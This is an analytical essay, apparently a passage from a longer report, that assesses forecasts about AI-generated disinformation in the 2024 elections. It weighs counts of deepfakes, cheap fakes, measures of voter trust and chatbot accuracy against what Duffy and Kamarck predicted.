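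Officials also found new ways to work together. Michigan's secretary of state, Jocelyn Benson, told an Aspen Institute conference in 2023 that six closely contested states were collaborating. This cooperation matters more now that CISA offers less help, particularly to small county offices that cannot afford their own security specialists.

### What Duffy thought would help

Duffy spoke at the panel about five weeks before election day, so she began with measures that were still possible. One was prebunking, which means warning people about a false claim or a manipulation technique before they meet it. In her version, officials and educators would warn about technique, telling people that a post that makes them suddenly angry or shocked is probably designed to make them share it, and that they should check it elsewhere first. This avoids arguing about which claims are true, which she thought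 had itself become divisive. But true news can also make people angry, and a voter who learns to distrust every alarming report may dismiss a real scandal.

She said prebunking had worked in other countries but didn't name a study. The political scientist John Carey and colleagues tested a more factual kind around the 2022 elections in the United States and Brazil, and published the results in 2025. They found that telling people in advance how officials keep elections secure raised confidence in elections. This is more direct support for the explanations Kamarck praised than for Duffy's advice about emotions.

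Duffy said polls showed wide agreement that platforms should tell people how to register, where their polling station is and when it is open. Google planned to put information from state and local election offices at the top of its search results. Duffy also encouraged people to volunteer at polling places, since election observers around the world find that voters' trust depends heavily on whether voting felt safe and orderly. But a good experience at one's own polling station may do little for trust in others, so a Republican in rural Arizona who likes the local poll workers may still distrust the count in Phoenix.

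Duffy and Kamarck gave advice on rumours that is difficult to combine. Duffy wanted news organisations to report the facts without reporting the rumour, because repetition makes a rumour feel true. Kamarck wanted to "flood the airwaves with truth" and praised Michigan's secretary of state for stamping "false" on a piece of misinformation and sending it back out. The better choice probably depends on how far a rumour has spread. Publicising an obscure rumour gives it a new audience, but once a presidential candidate has repeated it in a televised debate, staying silent does little to keep people from hearing it.

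Duffy's other proposals would take longer. She repeated her task force's call for free safety tools and for ways for platforms to warn one another. She said the same people may operate on fifty platforms, so what one company learns about them is of little use unless it tells the others. She also thought AI could help, which she admitted was rare for her. In September 2024 the Justice Department had seized 32 Russian-backed web domains, some of which imitated real news sites. AI might spot such sites sooner by looking for new ones with no history that suddenly attract heavy traffic or many complaints. She expected the operators to keep creating replacements.

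Duffy said that society would also have to examine how platforms reward content farms, though she did not propose a particular rule. The advocacy group Accountable Tech and nine other organisations had suggested "circuit breakers" that slow any post spreading unusually fast, and limits on mass resharing, according to Fast Company Middle East. Such measures need fewer moderators and do not require a company to decide what is true. But they would also slow accurate posts, such as a warning that a polling station had moved. Accountable Tech's co-founder, Jesse Lehrich, conceded that no such system could ignore content entirely.

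### Kamarck's case for real names and prosecution

Kamarck put more faith in the law. She wanted platforms to register accounts under real names, so that victims and prosecutors could find the people responsible for serious harm. She argued that existing laws on defamation, fraud and incitement cover much of the worst behaviour, but that the authorities and victims do not use them enough online. Her model was the case of Alex Jones, a broadcaster who claimed that the murders of children at Sandy Hook school were a hoax. The parents sued, and courts ordered him to pay hundreds of millions of dollars. For the longer term, she favoured regulating AI companies and auditing their algorithms.

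Lawsuits can make lying unprofitable, which most of Duffy's remedies cannot do, but they are slow. The trials in the Jones case came nearly ten years after the shooting, whereas an election dispute has to end within weeks. Lindsay similarly argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Election 2024* (2024) that criminal penalties for deepfakes come after the damage is done and do not deter foreign intelligence agencies. Requiring real names would not have stopped the Springfield rumour either, since Vance and Trump repeated it under their own names.

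Duffy pointed out that American police cannot simply arrest people who run content farms abroad. In the United States, the First Amendment restrains the government but not companies, which can publish or remove almost anything they like. Each platform therefore has its own rules, and people who dislike them can move to another. Duffy herself had stopped posting on X and moved to LinkedIn. She concluded that neither moderation nor government policy would be enough, and that people would have to learn to judge platforms for themselves, in "a bit of a caveat emptor situation". But she had just told the audience that people tend to choose platforms that feed their biases.

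## What happened in 2024 and how well Duffy's analysis held up

Less than a week before Americans voted, Duffy and Jacob Ware, a research fellow at the Council, published *Understanding the Threats to U.S. Election Security in 2024* (2024). They wrote that domestic extremists and falling trust were greater dangers than foreign interference or generative AI. They pointed to two assassination attempts on Trump, a record number of threats against public officials, and arson attacks on ballot boxes in Washington and Oregon.

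Duffy and Ware said that disinformation campaigns in Bangladesh, Serbia, South Africa and Zimbabwe had attacked institutions, intimidated officials and spread stories of fraud, and had particularly targeted women in prominent political roles. Generative AI had given such campaigns a new tool, they said, but its effect on results appeared to have "remained minimal". They gave no count or method for this judgement, which they made before the American vote.

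The article mentions one use of AI unrelated to fakes. Facebook's systems appeared to have automatically created pages for anti-government militias, which were organising on the platform to watch ballot boxes.

### Election week in the United States

Duffy chaired the Council on Foreign Relations panel on the information environment in the week of the election. She mostly asked questions, and AI barely came up. The main findings came from Harbath and Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher who had worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory.

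DiResta thought influencers had played a very significant part. They build an audience around a narrow shared identity, and it can be hard to tell when somebody is paying them. She said that *Wall Street Journal* reporters looked into the rumour about pets in Springfield by checking police reports and emergency calls, while influencers asked people in the street how they felt about it.

She had also spent election day following claims of fraud. Voting machines failed in Cambria County, a Trump-supporting part of Pennsylvania, and officials told voters to put their ballots in a locked box for scanning later. This was standard procedure, but people online said it was how the election would be stolen, and kept saying so long after the machines were working again. Trump also alleged irregularities in Philadelphia and Detroit.

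DiResta said these stories faded because Trump won, and she had no doubt they would have dominated the following days if he had lost. Nobody can test that, but it is plausible after 2020. It also fits Duffy's view that the problem was social, since a real breakdown and people who already expected fraud were enough for the rumour to take hold. When an audience member asked whether the information environment had decided the election, DiResta said nobody knew yet.

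### How much AI material people found

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined all 78 cases of AI use in the 2024 elections that the magazine *WIRED* had collected. They report in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that 39 of the cases involved no intent to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. But the 39 also include cases of chatbots giving wrong answers about elections, so some of them could still have done harm.

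The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Switzerland, collected more cases. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) covers all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024 and lists 215 incidents. According to IPIE's 2025 press release, researchers took the incidents from media reports and a scientific panel vetted them. Four-fifths of the countries had at least one incident, and 69 percent of the incidents were portrayed as having a harmful role. IPIE acknowledges that the effect on any particular election is still hard to measure.

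These two results are compatible because Kapoor and Narayanan judged the makers' intent, and a video made as a joke can still mislead people once somebody reposts it without saying it was a joke. Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters (2026), in *The good, the bad, and the obscure*, sort uses into kinds such as informing, dissenting, defaming and impersonating, rather than into two groups.

Both collections contain only cases that somebody noticed and reported, but a study in India examined messages people were sending one another. Of the two million WhatsApp messages that researchers analysed, 1,858 had gone viral, and fewer than two dozen of those contained AI-generated material. Simon and Altay (2025) cite this study in *Don't Panic Yet*, along with several counts by fact-checkers. AI-generated material made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on Meta's platforms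 during the elections, 1.35 percent of 1,695 checks by Logically Facts, and about 6 percent of the American examples collected by the News Literacy Project.

Fact-checkers choose what to examine and may miss a very good fake, so these percentages are rough. Simon and Altay had also doubted the alarm about AI before 2024. Still, counts made with different methods were all low. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtle ones.

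The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European Union and French elections combined. It found considerably more in the United States, though still a moderate number, according to *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

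CETaS also had analysts trace how three prominent American deepfakes spread. One was a parody video of Kamala Harris. The ten most influential accounts that shared it belonged to well-known people with right-leaning views, and its spread peaked after Elon Musk reposted it. Another falsely showed a Secret Service agent smiling during an attempt on Trump's life. Its ten most influential sharers included three news organisations and a fact-checking group, which gave it a larger audience by reporting that it was fake.

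In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell told a British parliamentary committee in January 2025 that CETaS had found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods meaningfully affected an election result. These falsehoods were few compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who watched deepfakes often already agreed with their message.

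One audio fake that attracted particular attention suggested that a pro-European candidate in Slovakia was committing electoral fraud. It went viral two days before the 2023 parliamentary election, which a pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay say its effect is unclear, and that distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian feeling probably explain both its popularity and the result.

In the other case, before the 2024 presidential primary, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice asked them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the trick depended on voters believing the president was personally calling to ask them to stay home.

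### Duffy's forecasts and the outcomes

Duffy often described risks without saying how large they would be or what would prove her wrong, so some of her forecasts cannot be scored.

| Forecast | What happened | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Many more people would be able to make convincing fakes | Politicians, influencers and ordinary voters all used AI, according to Stockwell | Correct |
| AI would increase distrust of elections | Distrust was widespread, but nobody has isolated AI's share of it | Too vague to score |
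| People would dismiss genuine evidence as AI | This happened in several countries, with unknown effects on opinion | Correct that it would happen |
| Audio fakes would be the highest risk, especially in the last week | The Slovak case fits, but it came before the forecast; the Biden call came in a primary | Not borne out in the United States |
| Content farms would use AI to profit from political falsehoods | IPIE could not identify a source for 46 percent of incidents | Too little evidence to score |
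| A slow count would encourage conspiracy theories | Trump's victory was clear by the next morning | Untested |
| Americans would spread most of the harmful material | Americans drove the best-documented cases, but foreign networks were active too | Mostly correct |
| Researchers, platforms and governments would work together less | Researchers lost data, and federal agencies stopped discussing content with platforms | Correct |

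The forecast about genuine evidence came true in a way that Duffy's example had not covered. Robinson stood to gain by calling real posts fake. But in Britain, people wrongly decided that a parliamentary candidate did not exist because his profile picture looked AI-edited, and he received online abuse. Stockwell blamed exaggerated talk about AI for helping such theories grow. In the United States, some people claimed that Biden's televised address on leaving the race was fake because his skin looked an odd colour.

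The bomb threats that disrupted the American election day may be an exception to Duffy and Ware's ranking of domestic threats above foreign ones. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, attributed the threats to Russia, but DiResta found no confirmation from federal agencies when the news broke. Duffy and Ware had also feared violence in the weeks after the vote, mainly if the result was unclear or Trump lost, but the result was clear and Trump won.

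The forecast about research makes the other results less certain. Harbath told the post-election panel that outsiders had less insight into the platforms than in earlier elections. Some counts of AI fakes may therefore be low because few people were able to look for them.

Duffy also described two hopes for 2024 on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast with Roth. She thought AI might make fact-checking much faster, and British fact-checkers did use it to decide which of the candidates' claims to check first. She also thought people might become so tired of unreliable material that they would seek out carefully vetted information. Harbath's conversations with students suggest otherwise, since the students found mainstream reporters less authentic than people they followed on YouTube. But Simon and Altay cite international surveys in which people still often turn to mainstream news despite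 trusting it little.

### Votes or trust

Whether AI did much damage in 2024 depends partly on what counts as damage. Analysts who look at votes reason that an election exists to decide who governs, so a fake that leaves the result unchanged has largely failed. They also have good evidence about political persuasion. Simon and Altay cite a combined analysis of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections. In another study, 1.7 million voters were shown an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

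If professional campaigns have this much trouble, a deepfake that someone sees once is unlikely to do better. In one survey, 48 percent of Americans said political deepfakes had influenced their choice, but people are poor judges of what changed their minds. This evidence can't rule out a shift of a few thousand votes in a very close state, which Kamarck feared.

Trust is worth examining because an election must also convince the losers that they lost. A fake that wins no votes can still leave people unsure what is real. The final CETaS report of 2024 warned that AI could end up "eroding trust in the information environment", according to Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* (2024).

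Trust in election results is the fairer test of Duffy's argument, because she worried more about people rejecting results than about fakes changing them. But changes in trust are much harder to connect to AI. By DiResta's account, fraud stories lost their force as soon as Trump won, although the technology had not changed. To determine how much AI contributed to any loss of trust, researchers would need to follow the same voters over several elections and compare those who saw many fakes with those who saw few.

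Neither measure captures the abuse some candidates faced. People made pornographic deepfakes of female British politicians, many of whom said the images had distressed them. Stockwell warned that such abuse could discourage women from standing. Voters would then have fewer candidates to choose from, even if the deepfakes changed no votes.

### What AI added to cheap fakes

Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that none of their 39 deceptive cases would have cost more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. In India, somebody cut the word "not" out of a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict victory for his opponent. In the News Literacy Project's American collection, cheap fakes were seven times as common as AI-generated material.

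Foreign governments' operatives seem to have reached a similar conclusion. The Atlantic Council (2024) quotes an August 2024 Microsoft report that found many operatives had gone back to simple edits, misleading descriptions and trusted logos on false stories. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people readily accept crude material when they already agree with its message, so its makers gain little by improving its quality.

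The best counterargument is that AI lets people make more deceptive content. A few hundred dollars is little to a political party, but it is a lot to a schoolchild, or to a content farm that wants a thousand videos. CETaS found software that created fake profiles on X, wrote their posts and had them like and repost one another. It also found AI-generated falsehoods about local candidates, whom few people would have paid an editor to attack.

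AI also helped campaigns that were not trying to deceive anyone. Parties in India, which has more than 22 languages, used it to translate their messages. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders of Harvard argue that the focus on misinformation has drawn attention away from AI's larger role as a tool for mass communication, according to Schneier on Security's *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* (2024).

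Kapoor and Narayanan are persuasive about the famous fakes of 2024, which people could have made without AI. Their cost estimates are less useful for judging mass production, because they priced each fake separately. But people don't have more time to watch fakes just because more are produced, and there is little sign so far that mass-produced political fakes found large audiences.

### A weak threat or good preparation

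Low numbers could also mean that the warnings worked. After signing the accord in Munich, technology companies set out plans to block certain requests, label AI-generated material and add watermarks, according to The New Republic (2024). Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering election questions late in the American campaign. US intelligence officials repeatedly warned the public about foreign operations. Carr and Köhler note in *AI-pocalypse Now* (2024) that people quickly exposed the Biden call and a set of deepfake videos aimed at Taiwan's January election. Harbath thought prebunking had probably helped as well.

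But these protections were uneven. Roth had expected platforms to protect American voters best. If preparation were the main reason for the low numbers, AI fakes should have been more common in other countries. In South Africa, researchers found very little AI-generated material, and most of it was crude. In Bangladesh, deepfakes made up an estimated 1.9 percent of the material that fact-checkers examined. CETaS found more viral AI disinformation in the United States than in Britain or the European Union.

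This comparison is imperfect because richer countries also have more people looking for fakes. DiResta said that very few of the false fraud claims she saw on X on election day received a correcting note from users. Little stopped the people making those claims from using AI, yet they mostly relied on rumours and real events. Preparation probably limited the damage from particular fakes, such as the Biden call, but weak demand better explains why there were so few fakes.

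### Whether 2024 predicts later elections

Kapoor and Narayanan recall that people predicted waves of AI misinformation when OpenAI announced its GPT-2 language model in 2019 and when Meta released LLaMA in 2023, but neither wave arrived. Better software does not remove the obstacles that they and Simon and Altay describe, such as limited attention and loyalty to familiar sources.

Others think 2024 came too early to be a guide. Linzer and Harper warn in *Countdown to the Midterms* (2025) that the year's success should not "be mistaken for stability". Stockwell says in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (2025) that AI tools have "rapidly evolved" since 2024.

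Experiments in which people talk with chatbots give this view some support. Simon and Altay report that such conversations have weakened belief in conspiracy theories, eased concerns about a vaccine and reduced prejudice against undocumented immigrants. The chatbots were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages.

Early evidence suggests that chatbots persuade by supplying facts and answering each person's objections. In the study of conspiracy theories, the chatbot weakened belief in false theories but not in true ones, such as the CIA's secret MK Ultra programme. That may make chatbots less useful for spreading falsehoods. But it is still unclear how closely their persuasiveness depends on accuracy, and a chatbot can also select facts to defend a dubious position.

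AI can change people's minds when they argue with it, which is very different from scrolling past a fake video. But the researchers paid their participants, and Simon and Altay say it is unclear whether people would engage the same way outside an experiment. In 2025, getting voters into such conversations also cost more than ordinary campaigning.

That obstacle is shrinking as people start conversations with chatbots themselves. Hendrix (2026) writes in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions now use chatbots to find election information. The habit was still uncommon in 2025, when 7 percent of people in international surveys that Simon and Altay cite used generative AI to get news, up from 5 percent in 2024.

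In February 2024, the news outlet Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study examined how five AI models answered questions about the American election. They found that the answers "were often inaccurate, misleading, and even downright harmful", as Simon and Altay report. Another study found that chatbots did somewhat better on questions about that year's British election.

Roth came closer to predicting this problem than Duffy did. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast in December 2023, he said that local news had become so weak that people searching for information often found nothing, and that AI would fill the gap with convincing text that might be false. Few people relied on chatbots for news in 2024, so their mistakes had little chance to matter. That year is therefore a reasonable guide to how voters treat fake videos and recordings, but a poor guide to what happens when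 they ask a chatbot where and when to vote.
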